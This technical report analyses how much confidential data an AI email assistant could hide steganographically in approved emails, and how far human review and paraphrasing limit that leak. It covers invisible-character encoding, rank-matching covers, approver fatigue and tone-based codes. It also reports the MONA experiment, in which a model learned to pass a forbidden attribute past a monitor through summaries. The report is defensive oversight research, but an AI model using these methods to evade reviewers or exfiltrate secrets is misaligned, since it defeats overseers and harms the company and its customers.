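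Hiding methods are still improving, but they have little left to gain. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) address the capacity that some methods lose when several possible messages would lead to the same token. In their scheme, the receiver keeps a list of up to about a million candidate messages and uses later tokens to rule out the wrong ones. They prove that the scheme's capacity approaches the entropy, and in tests on three models it carried more hidden data than seven earlier methods did. A defender should therefore assume that a capable sender can use all of the entropy.

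These rates hold only if the text arrives unchanged. Schemes built to survive edits carry so much less that *STEAD* (2026) reports its capacity in bits per thousand tokens.

### Why newer models lower the entropy ceiling

The rates above fall from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7b because a better model usually predicts the next token with more certainty. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) illustrates this with a sentence about the Gallic wars that breaks off after "Gaius Julius". Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%. If the probability is exactly 95% and the other 5% is spread evenly over ten tokens, the entropy is about 0.45 bits, compared with three bits for a choice among eight equally likely words.

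Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in two newer models in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*. They hid news texts in longer cover texts, using a method that preserves the model's probabilities. They set the temperature to 0.7, which makes a model favor its likeliest tokens more strongly. The hidden text was 5.35% as long as its cover when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the cover, but 3.38% as long with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a difference they attribute to the second model's lower entropy. At these rates, a 1,200-character email could hide roughly 64 and 41 characters, respectively.

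Jiang and colleagues' own method roughly tripled the capacity, to 17.28% and 10.67%. Part of the gain comes from compressing the hidden text more efficiently, and part from choosing more evenly among the model's most likely tokens than the model would, which lets the sender exceed the entropy ceiling. They have no proof that the result is undetectable, and their detectors were right up to 57% of the time. That small loss of secrecy wouldn't matter against an approver who only reads the emails.

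Making the model more predictable does not shrink the approvable set. If the company sets the temperature to zero, the model picks its most likely token at each step and writes the same email every time it gets the same input. The entropy ceiling is then zero, and any hidden message would make the email differ from the one the model should have written. But the approver does not know what the model should have written, and would approve the same alternatives as before. Lowering the entropy reduces the leak only if the company also checks that the model's choices match its probabilities.

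### Hiding one text inside another of the same length

Norelli and Bronstein showed how much a cover text can hold when its statistics don't have to be perfect. Their method, Calgacus, hides a meaningful text inside a different one with the same number of tokens. In two examples, a recipe for roast boar and a speech praising Julius Caesar each conceal the same written attack on him.

Every token has a rank, which is its position in the model's list of likely next tokens given the preceding text. The method chooses each token of the cover text to have the same rank as the token at the same position in the hidden text. A well-written hidden text consists mostly of highly ranked tokens, so the cover text does too, and it reads fairly naturally.

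A cover text can hide another text of equal length without exceeding the entropy ceiling, because ordinary prose contains far fewer bits than its length suggests. If a 270-token text averages 3.5 bits per token, specifying it takes about 945 bits. A 270-token cover text with the same entropy can carry about that many.

To measure how natural their cover texts were, Norelli and Bronstein compared them with 1,000 Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens. They hid three of the posts in 100 different cover texts each, and had Llama 3 8B calculate how probable every text was. The cover texts fell within the range of the real posts, but on average they were less probable than the posts they concealed, because the method matches the ranks of tokens and not their probabilities. Where "Caesar" should follow more than 95% of the time, the cover text gets the top-ranked token only if the hidden text has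 a top-ranked token at the same position. In a magazine article they analyzed, only about 40% of tokens were top-ranked. The method therefore does not meet Cachin's definition of undetectable, although a person reading a single email has no original to compare it with.

Hiding a secret inside other text works better for some secrets than others. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a random string of 32 letters and digits, the cover text turned into nonsense, because the model could not predict the string. An agent could not send the company's key this way without alarming the approver. A paragraph about a customer's illness would be much easier to hide, because it is ordinary prose.

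The length of text the method can hide depends heavily on the scenario. Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous (2026), in *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, ran 2,600 trials with messages of 10 to 500 tokens in ten scenarios, each with its own prompts. The method failed at 20 tokens in the worst scenario and at 450 in the best. The scenarios that supported long messages were those with an average rank below 25. The best could hide a text as long as one of the assistant's 270-token emails. A company that tested only the worst scenario might conclude that nothing longer than a sentence could leak. An average over scenarios would also be misleading, because an attacker can try many and use the one that works best.

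### The ceilings for twenty emails a day

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant's emails have one bit of entropy per token, as if it chose between two equally likely tokens at every step. A 270-token email can then hide at most 270 bits, which is more than the 256-bit key. Twenty such emails a day can carry up to 5,400 bits. If the assistant leaked one yes-or-no fact per customer, that would cover 5,400 customers for a fact as likely to be true as false, or about 67,000 customers for a diagnosis that one in a hundred of them has.

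At the rate Yan and Murawaki measured for Llama-2-7b, an email can hide 964 bits, about 30 times the length of the 32-bit secrets that Meier and colleagues trained models to send. At that rate, the key takes up only about 72 tokens, or some 53 words. The table applies the same calculation to the other models and to a sender that could send any text.

| Basis | Bits per token | Bits per email | Bits per day | Tokens needed for the key |
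|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative entropy | 1 | 270 | 5,400 | 256 |
| Llama-2-7b, measured | 3.57 | 964 | 19,278 | 72 |
| OPT-1.3b, measured | 4.70 | 1,269 | 25,380 | 55 |
| GPT-2, measured | 5.93 | 1,601 | 32,022 | 44 |
| Any text of 270 tokens | 16.6 | 4,485 | 89,692 | 16 |

The measured rates come from older models continuing web pages, and a current model answering customers would probably have lower entropy. But the entropy would have to be much lower, below 0.05 bits per token, to keep the full 256-bit key from leaking within one day. A model that predictable would write nearly the same email every time it got the same question.

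The approvable-set ceiling lies between the entropy of the emails the approver would pass and the 4,485 bits in the last row. If the approver would accept 20 alternatives at a typical token, the ceiling would be about 1,170 bits per email. Nobody has counted the alternatives, and their number depends on the approver as well as the email. Until the company has evidence for a smaller set, the only ceiling it can defend for approval alone is the last row's, about 89,700 bits a day.

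## What human review takes away

A person who reads each email and rejects the nonsense greatly lowers the ceiling of 89,700 bits a day. How much the agent can still leak depends on whether it can predict the approver's decisions, and on what the company does when the approver catches a hidden message.

### Rejections the agent can predict

Suppose the sender could use any of N texts to carry a hidden message, and the approver would accept a share a of them. A sender that knows which texts will pass avoids the others, so the capacity of one email falls from log₂ N to

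log₂(aN) = log₂ N − log₂(1/a).

An approver who would reject half of the texts reduces what the sender can hide by one bit, and one who would reject 999 out of every 1,000 reduces it by ten bits. If an email could otherwise hide 270 bits, even the stricter approver leaves 260, which is enough for the 256-bit key.

The receiver does not need to know which texts the approver would reject, because a code can assign many different texts to each hidden message and the sender can pick one that the approver will accept.

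Reading for sense removes far more than this because it applies to every word. It might leave about 1,170 of the 4,485 bits in each email. Halving the number of acceptable tokens at every point would remove another 270 bits, one per token, but the approver would have to object to half of the harmless alternatives everywhere, for example by sending back an email because it says "arrive" where "come" would do. Approvers look for mistakes and improper content, and rejecting a few more emails on those grounds barely changes the capacity.

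### Rejections the agent cannot predict

Some rejections depend on chance, such as which colleague is on duty. When the approver rejects a draft in the email example, the customer gets a fixed reply, so the receiver knows that a message is missing but not what it contained. Information theorists call this an erasure channel. If each email has the same chance a of getting through, whatever its text, the capacity is

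a × log₂ N

bits per email. Rejecting half of all drafts at random takes off 135 of the 270 bits, compared with one bit when the sender can predict the rejections.

Random rejection also stops half of the company's honest email, and it does little to protect the key. The whole key fits in one email, so the receiver has a 50% chance of getting it, which is a min-entropy leakage of 255 bits. If the sender repeats the key in the next email, the chance rises to 75%.

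The specification for the email assistant assumes that the sender knows how the approver decides, so only a truly random rejection, such as one drawn by the mail system, counts as unpredictable. For all other rejections, the company has to use log₂(aN).

### When one detection ends the agent's access

Rejecting an email blocks only that email, but detecting a hidden message can stop all future emails if the company then shuts the agent down immediately. Let d be the probability that the approver catches any one hidden message. The probability that exactly k messages pass before the approver catches one is (1 − d)^k × d, and k averages (1 − d)/d. If d is 5%, an average of 19 messages pass first. At 270 bits each, they carry 5,130 bits, nearly a full day's leak.

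| Chance of catching each message | Messages that pass first, on average | Bits leaked, on average | Chance that the first message passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 26,730 | 99% |
| 5% | 19 | 5,130 | 95% |
| 20% | 4 | 1,080 | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 270 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 68 | 20% |

The sender can lower d by hiding less in each message. If halving the hidden bits also halves d, the total leak stays about the same and takes twice as long. If it cuts d to a quarter, the total leak doubles. Statistical evidence behaves more like the second case. For example, if a writer prefers "big" to "large" nine times in ten, a sender who hides a bit in every such choice produces a relative entropy of 0.53 bits per word. Using a random half of the choices carries half as many bits, but the relative entropy falls to 0.17 bits, less than a third. Against an overseer who counts words, a sender can therefore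 leak more in total by hiding less in each message.

Review works as a filter only if it stops the message that does the harm. Because the key fits in one email, review protects it only if d is close to 100%. Even an approver who catches 80% of hidden messages has a one-in-five chance of missing the first. Review is a better filter for the facts about customers, because that harm grows with the number of messages. With d at 20%, the agent leaks an average of about 1,080 yes-or-no facts before the company shuts it down, instead of 5,400 every day.

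Review can also work as a deterrent, by making the sender decide not to try. Suppose a message that passes is worth G to the sender, and detection costs it L. Trying is a bad bet if dL is larger than (1 − d)G, or

L > G × (1 − d)/d.

If d is 5%, the sender has reason to hold back only if it would lose more than 19 times as much from detection as it would gain from success. That may be true of a misaligned model that hopes to keep its position for years, or of an attacker who spent months getting a tampered model into the company. It is unlikely for an outsider who plants instructions in a customer's email, because they can send another. A sender that expects to lose its access soon also has little reason to hold back.

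### The cost of false alarms

These calculations leave out honest emails that look suspicious. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains a hidden message, and the approver correctly judges 80% of emails with hidden messages and 80% of those without. In 1,000 emails, or 50 days of work, the approver will probably catch the one hidden message but will also flag about 200 honest emails. On average, only about one flagged email in 250 contains a hidden message.

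A company that shut its agent down at the first alarm would lose an honest agent after an average of four emails. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the average would be 99 emails, or about five days. The company will therefore want to investigate alarms before acting on them. But an investigator who rereads the email has the same difficulty as the approver, since a well-encrypted message looks like ordinary variation in wording. After 50 alarms in which investigators found nothing, an approver will probably stop raising them, which lowers d.

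Better information can help an approver with other kinds of misuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared screens on which people approved or rejected an agent's requests. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers evidence of the agent's earlier actions. A summary of each request's consequences seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but reviewers who had the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who had only a log. A log of earlier actions can expose a request that completes a forbidden plan, but it is much less useful for finding a hidden message, because an honest assistant would have read the same files and answered the same customer.

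### What readers notice

Yan and Murawaki tested whether people could spot messages hidden with their range-coding method, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. For each of three models, they mixed 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 ordinary ones, then asked three evaluators to tell them apart. The evaluators were right 47.8% of the time for GPT-2, 46.6% for OPT-1.3b and 50.6% for Llama-2-7b. Random guesses on 500 texts would usually be right between 45% and 55% of the time.

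For GPT-2, the evaluators flagged 47% of the texts with hidden messages. Their overall accuracy implies that they flagged 52% of the ordinary texts. The detection rate d is no higher than the false alarm rate when messages are hidden this well, so an approver can catch 5% of them only by flagging about 5% of all emails. A rule that shuts the agent down at the first alarm would then stop an honest agent as quickly as a dishonest one.

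Yan and Murawaki remark that statistical classifiers do better than people at this task because they can combine many faint clues. Classifiers have this advantage only if the hiding method leaves such clues, and Yan and Murawaki's own classifiers also did no better than chance on these messages.

Some methods leave clues that people can see as well. When Meier and colleagues told readers to look for hidden messages, the readers were right 79–80% of the time on single texts and 86–91% on pairs. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which claims that the models "can evade human detection".

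Clumsy and careful methods differ most where only one word fits. Yan and Murawaki give an example in which "coli" is almost certain to come next. A clumsy method that has to encode a bit there may choose another word, which the reader sees as a mistake. A careful method encodes almost nothing there and puts the bits where several words would fit.

Incoherence can make hidden messages much easier for a classifier to detect. In *Anchored Sliding Window*, Yan, Meng and Murawaki (2026) hid random bits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 500 questions. When the model was given the question and everything it had written so far, a classifier trying to detect the hidden bits was right 56% of the time. They also tested an earlier method that gives the model only the most recent tokens, so that the hidden message can survive small edits. The answers became much less coherent, and the classifier was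 right 95.5% of the time. They also carried about two hidden bits per token instead of one, because more words are plausible when the model has less context. An approver who rejects incoherent drafts would remove the extra bit per token but leave the first.

### Why fluency ratings do not test detection

Some studies report that people found texts with hidden messages natural or well written. In *TI-StegoAlign*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) had ten evaluators rate the output of six hiding methods on five-point scales for fluency, coherence and consistency with a reference text. Their own method got the highest ratings on all three, but they did not ask the evaluators whether any text hid a message. They also tested three classifiers on detecting hidden messages, which were right 51%, 62% and 69% of the time on the same method.

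A text can read well and still carry a hidden message. All 1,024 versions of the letter with ten synonyms are equally fluent, and an honest email with a typo would be rated lower than any of them. High ratings suggest that a reader will not notice anything strange, which makes an approver less likely to detect the message, but the ratings do not provide a value for d.

Detection scores also depend on the ordinary texts used for comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested Discop, a 2023 method that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and their classifiers were right 74% of the time on average. Their source texts were news items, film reviews and tweets written by people, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize machine writing in general. That would not help an approver whose assistant writes every email, with or without a hidden message.

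### How attention falls with volume

Readers in detection studies know they are looking for hidden messages, but someone who approves email all day has other things to think about. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" for what happens when "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

Anthropic has an unusually large amount of data on this from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently review some kinds of request more carefully than others. In the email example, a 3% rejection rate would remove only 0.04 of each email's 270 bits if the sender could predict the rejections, and about eight bits if it could not.

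Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

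If an approver's chance of catching a hidden message fell in the same way, the average number of hidden messages that pass before one is caught would rise from about five to 19. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. Anthropic also published the results to explain why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default. But anyone could read the dangerous commands, which is not true of a hidden message, so an approver seems unlikely to catch hidden messages more often than the testers caught the commands.

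The automated check blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands. A human approver added almost nothing to a good automatic check for visible dangers, since the testers caught only six commands that it had missed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Attention can also fall over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents on GitHub. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of the agent Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of another agent, Devin. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more often. An analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments suggested that habit was a more likely explanation than reviewers having learned that the agents deserved more trust. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person.

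Asking people to review more can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as more cases arrive. In the model, the system is safest when it sends the reviewer a moderate share of cases, and an attacker can flood the reviewer with requests to get a harmful one through. The limit of 20 emails a day keeps the assistant from flooding the company's approver, but other work can still tire the approver.

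The same paper found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Disagreement makes some rejections hard to predict, which ought to reduce the capacity. But a sender can avoid most of the loss by sending only emails that no reviewer would question.

Some approvers also edit the messages they review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used before sending them. Such edits can damage a hidden message that approval alone would leave intact.

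### What a reader cannot see

An approver sees one draft, not the alternatives the agent could have written. When every alternative is acceptable, the approver cannot tell from the draft alone why the agent chose it.

Some characters are invisible even to a suspicious reader. Meier and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration in which Rehberger extracted sensitive personal data from Microsoft's Copilot by hiding it in invisible characters from Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use for text. If one invisible character stands for 0 and another for 1, a row of 256 of them can hold the company's key, and the email looks the same on the screen. For such a message, d is zero however carefully the approver reads. The company has to rely on the mail system to convert the message to plain text and then send exactly the text that the approver saw.

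### What review does stop

Review works well when the harm lies in the meaning of the text. An approver can recognize a password, a patient's name or a paragraph copied from a confidential contract if they are paying attention and know what is confidential. Without review or an automatic filter, a sender could write the whole key as 64 letters and digits, and the receiver could read it without a code.

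A reader can also reject out-of-place content, such as a random string, a long digression, or a recipe in reply to a question about a delivery. This rules out some hiding methods, for example sending a random key with Norelli and Bronstein's rank-matching method.

Human review stops plain disclosure and odd content, so the sender has to use a code that produces sensible email and that the receiver already knows. Review may defeat planted instructions if the model that follows them is poor at hiding messages. It does little against someone who has trained a code into the model's weights or who controls the server that runs the model.

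### Subliminal learning

Text can also carry hidden information that nobody meant to put there. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the trait. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

For *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told the model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction produced no such change.

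Harmful traits also passed this way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it misbehave more generally. They had it produce lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, while control models did so less than 1% of the time. Some of the misaligned answers called for crime and violence.

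Cloud and colleagues checked the data in three ways, none of which reliably revealed the traits. They inspected the most frequent outputs by hand, asked a language model to look for references to the trait, and showed the data to a model in its prompt, without training it, to see whether its preferences changed.

One reason may be that the signal is spread over many texts. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers in such lists with random draws that kept only the frequency of each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% survived in four OLMo models, so the frequencies explain less of the effect there. Someone who reads one list at a time has little chance of noticing that certain numbers are slightly too common across 10,000 lists.

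The effect is strongest when both models start from the same weights before their training diverges. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in that case, one small training step on the first model's output moves the second model toward the first, or at least not away from it. In their experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model.

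A shared starting point is not strictly necessary. When Tang and colleagues used the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 97% of the trained students favored the target animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in different orders, 19% did, and the typical difference was less than one point.

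Skills can pass between models, as preferences can. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. When a copy of the original model was trained on those answers, it got better at counting letters, though its accuracy stayed far below its teacher's 97.6%. A different model, Nemotron, did not improve.

Subliminal learning is a slow way to get secrets out of a company by email. The receiver would have to train a model on the emails, preferably one with the same starting point as the assistant. At 20 emails a day, collecting 10,000 texts would take 500 days. In the experiments, models passed on general tendencies and skills, which are much less specific than a 256-bit key. A ceiling based on counting texts covers subliminal learning too, because a model trained on the emails cannot learn more about the company's secrets than the emails reveal.

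## Paraphrasing before sending

An approver who only reads emails leaves the agent free to choose their wording. A company can remove most of that freedom by having a paraphraser (a trusted model or person) rewrite every draft, keeping its meaning but discarding its wording. The approver then reads the rewritten email, and the mail system sends exactly that text. The approver has to come last because the paraphraser can make mistakes.

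The paraphraser should not have access to the confidential files. If it sees only the draft, the email it produces cannot reveal more about the files than the draft did. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If a secret X affects the final text Z only through the draft Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Min-entropy leakage obeys the same rule. How far the leak falls below that limit depends on how many drafts the paraphraser makes indistinguishable. Suppose the approver would accept 1,000 replies with different meanings, and the agent could word each of them in a million ways. A choice among these billion texts carries about 30 bits. A perfect paraphraser would treat all the wordings of a reply alike, so the receiver could learn only which of the 1,000 replies the agent chose, which is about 10 bits.

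Real paraphrasers copy some phrases, keep the order of the points and reuse the layout, so some of the other 20 bits survive too. A paraphraser leaks less if it makes random choices the sender cannot foresee. If it always turned the same draft into the same text, a sender with a copy of it could try drafts until one produced the intended text.

### Keeping everything or only what is relevant

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) compared two kinds of paraphraser in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*. A plain paraphraser sees only the draft and is told to change the phrasing and format but keep all the information. A context-aware paraphraser also sees the question the draft answers, and keeps only what is relevant to answering it.

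In one of the paper's hiding schemes, a chatbot starts its answer by stating its own age, a number from 0 to 63 that encodes a six-bit message. A plain paraphraser ought to keep the age, since it is part of what the text says, but a context-aware paraphraser can drop it because the user didn't ask for it.

In the email example, an outsider may have written the question, so if the paraphraser sees the customer's message as context, any instructions hidden in it would reach the paraphraser as well as the agent. An employee could avoid this by giving the paraphraser a one-line description of what the reply is for instead of the message.

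### How Roger and Greenblatt tested it

To show that a model could hide its reasoning from an overseer, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to open its answers with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an intermediate result in working out the user's politics. The model then gave opinions that matched the user's 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that had to answer directly. A control model that opened with one of the sentences at random did no better than the one that answered directly, so the improvement came from what the sentences encoded.

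They then measured how much hidden information a paraphraser leaves, using a test with four steps:

1. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer that hides the bits.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding scheme tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

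Without the quality check, the encoder could win trivially by submitting a string of code as its answer, and the paraphraser could win by deleting everything.

The questions were 256 general instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT. GPT-4 wrote most of the answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker model as the paraphraser because it is less likely to understand a hidden message and carry it into the new text. They tried six hiding schemes. Two were watermarks, which ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat because they needed access to the model's word probabilities.

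| Scheme | What carries the message | Message length | More than 1 bit per answer left after context-aware paraphrasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two watermarks | Slight preferences for some tokens over others | Adjustable | No |
| Introductions | Which of 16 opening sentences the answer uses | 4 bits | No |
| Ages | The age the chatbot gives | 6 bits | No |
| Acronyms | An invented name or acronym of six characters | 30 bits | Yes |
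| Scratchpads | Whatever method the model thinks of | 30 bits | Yes |

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits in each answer without a noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. They say this figure depends on using a context-aware paraphraser and penalizing abnormal answers.

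The acronym scheme shows why the second condition is necessary. When a user asked for a password, the model suggested "6JUSHQ", which was the hidden message. The paraphraser kept it because changing the password would have changed the answer. In another case, the model set a story in a town called NNOLMH, and the paraphraser kept the name.

Roger and Greenblatt therefore had GPT-3.5-Turbo score how suspicious each answer looked. To get around this, they also let the encoder check its own answers and replace suspicious ones with ordinary answers that hid nothing. This version still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser without a penalty for suspiciousness.

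The same paper uses a rough calculation to show why such schemes are hard to stop. Suppose a decoder spots a hidden message of n bits with probability q, and the paraphraser independently spots it with the same probability. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q) bits. For a 30-bit message, that is 7.5 bits if each spots half the messages, and still 2.7 bits if each spots 90%.

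### The capacity formula

To turn these results into bits, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. Call this fraction f, and let n be the length of the message in bits. They assumed that whenever the decoder fails, the true message is equally likely to be any of the other 2^n − 1. The capacity is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2^n − 1)/(1 − f)).

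The first term is the receiver's uncertainty before seeing the text, and the other two are the uncertainty that remains afterward. If one 30-bit message in ten arrives intact, n is 30, f is 0.1, and

C = 30 − 0.33 − 27.14 ≈ 2.5 bits.

One might expect 3 bits, a tenth of 30. The missing half bit is the cost of not knowing which messages arrived intact.

The formula understates the capacity when the decoder gets only part of a message right. Suppose it always recovers 29 of the 30 bits, but the receiver never knows which one is wrong. No message arrives intact, so f is zero and the formula gives practically zero bits. But the receiver has narrowed a billion possibilities down to 30, which is a gain of about 25 bits. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other ways of estimating capacity and found that the choice made little difference to their results, so the error was probably small for their six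 schemes. It could be large for a scheme that tends to lose only a few bits of each message.

The formula gives mutual information, which is an average, so it can also obscure a small chance of a large leak. With n at 30 and f at 0.1, the receiver's chance of guessing the message on the first try rises from one in a billion to one in ten. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 26.7 bits, even though the channel's capacity is 2.5 bits.

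### Why 3 bits per kilobyte is not an upper bound

The figure describes six schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built in 2023. They argue that it would be an upper bound if models could not hide messages any better than these schemes do. That assumption has some support, because the schemes could run arbitrary programs and the encoder and decoder could agree on all the details beforehand. But they also concede that a more advanced model, after long training, might exploit irregularities of language that people have not noticed. And in the email example, someone who controls the server can run any encoding program, including ones written since 2023.

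Roger and Greenblatt also left out schemes that exploit weaknesses of a particular paraphraser. A draft might contain instructions that make the paraphraser copy a passage word for word, or a structure that it doesn't rewrite properly. They excluded these schemes because they expect a developer to train the paraphraser against such tricks after the suspect model's weights are fixed.

That is a reasonable expectation for a misaligned model, or for one that somebody tampered with before the company installed it, but not for planted instructions. An outsider can write those long after the company has chosen its paraphraser, send several versions in customer emails, and see from the replies which features of a draft survive paraphrasing. The specification for the email assistant assumes a sender that knows how the approver decides, so it would be inconsistent to assume that the same sender knows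 nothing about the paraphraser.

### Messages built to survive edits

Most of the dense hiding methods described earlier fail if anyone changes a single word. Later methods tolerate changes but hide far less information in the same amount of text.

*STEAD* uses a diffusion language model, which fills in words at several places in a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Words filled in at the same step do not depend on one another, so a change to one does not spoil the rest. The method hides the same bits at three or more such places, and the receiver takes a majority vote. *STEAD* carries between 33 and 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, depending on how tightly the sender restricts the model to its most likely words. The higher figure is only about 1% of the model's entropy.

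An earlier method, PSARS, carried 13.8 bits per 1,000 tokens in the same comparison. It works even if the receiver does not have the language model. Yan and colleagues put its usual capacity at 0.001 to 0.1 bits per token, which they consider too low to be practical.

It may be practical enough for stealing a key. At 13.8 bits per 1,000 tokens, a 270-token email carries 3.7 bits, so the 256-bit key would take 69 emails. At the rates reported for the diffusion method, an email carries 9 to 23 bits, so the key would take 12 to 29 emails, or at most a day and a half.

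These methods survive light editing, but nobody has shown that they survive a full paraphrase. When one word in ten was replaced with a synonym, the diffusion method still recovered more than 80% of the hidden data, while methods without protection against edits recovered almost nothing. A paraphraser changes far more words than that, merges sentences, and moves clauses.

Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, tested paraphrasing against two methods of hiding bits, one in a text's wording and one in its meaning. The wording method, a kind of watermark, stayed reliable when a language model paraphrased up to 5% of the text, but its reliability fell quickly beyond that. In the meaning method, a separate program assigns any passage to one of two groups by its meaning, and the sender redrafts each passage until it falls in the group that stands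 for the next hidden bit. Rewording a passage seldom moves it to the other group, so the hidden messages were recovered perfectly even when the paraphraser rewrote half of the text. The meaning method also needed about a hundredth as many tokens per hidden bit.

The tests were small, with 12 texts for the wording method and 20 for the meaning method, and each text hid only three bits. But Perry and colleagues also paraphrased 1,000 whole messages and checked whether each stayed in its group. With their better way of dividing passages, 91.6% did, as did 95% to 97% of shorter messages.

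By Shannon's theory, a bit that arrives correctly 95% of the time leaks 0.71 bits of information. If an email had five passages that could each carry one such bit, about 3.6 bits would survive a complete paraphrase, all of them through choices of content. Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte allows the same amount for a 1.2-kilobyte email.

### Choices that a faithful paraphrase has to keep

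A paraphraser that preserves meaning must keep the draft's choices about which facts to mention, which to stress and whether to present them as good or bad news. If the agent encodes a hidden message in those choices, a more faithful paraphraser will transmit it more reliably.

A model learned to do this without being taught a code in an experiment from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan based on the summary alone. A second model monitored the summaries and penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed artificial data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

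After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It was passing the nationality to itself through the summary, so its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications.

A Welsh teacher applied to borrow $5,000, with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low and her profession as stable. The summary for an English applicant with identical details described her as having very little disposable income and an employment history that needed checking. Both summaries gave the same figures, and a loan officer could have written either. A faithful paraphrase of the English applicant's summary would keep its doubtful tone.

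Farquhar and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the model for how good each summary looked to an overseer, rather than for whether the later decision turned out to be correct. Using a code then no longer increased the model's reward, and nationality stopped affecting its decisions. This helps developers prevent codes that arise by accident in training, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who deliberately trains a code into the model.

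In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) repeated the loan experiment with a smaller model that they trained to write positive summaries of Welsh applicants and negative summaries of English ones. The trained model and an untrained copy both predicted the loan decisions from these summaries with 88% accuracy. A code based on tone therefore needs no secret key, and anyone who suspects it can read it. A person approving one email at a time has little reason to suspect it, because they would expect a weak application to get a cautious summary.

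In a further test, Anwar and colleagues taught a model six ways of marking nationality in a loan summary, then had two paraphrasers rewrite 1,000 summaries of each kind. They instructed the mild paraphraser to keep every detail, and the aggressive one to break up any possible code in the formatting, word choice or sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The decoder read every mark correctly before paraphrasing. The table gives its accuracy afterward. Guessing would be right about half the time.

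| What marks the nationality | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or one that raises invented concerns | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

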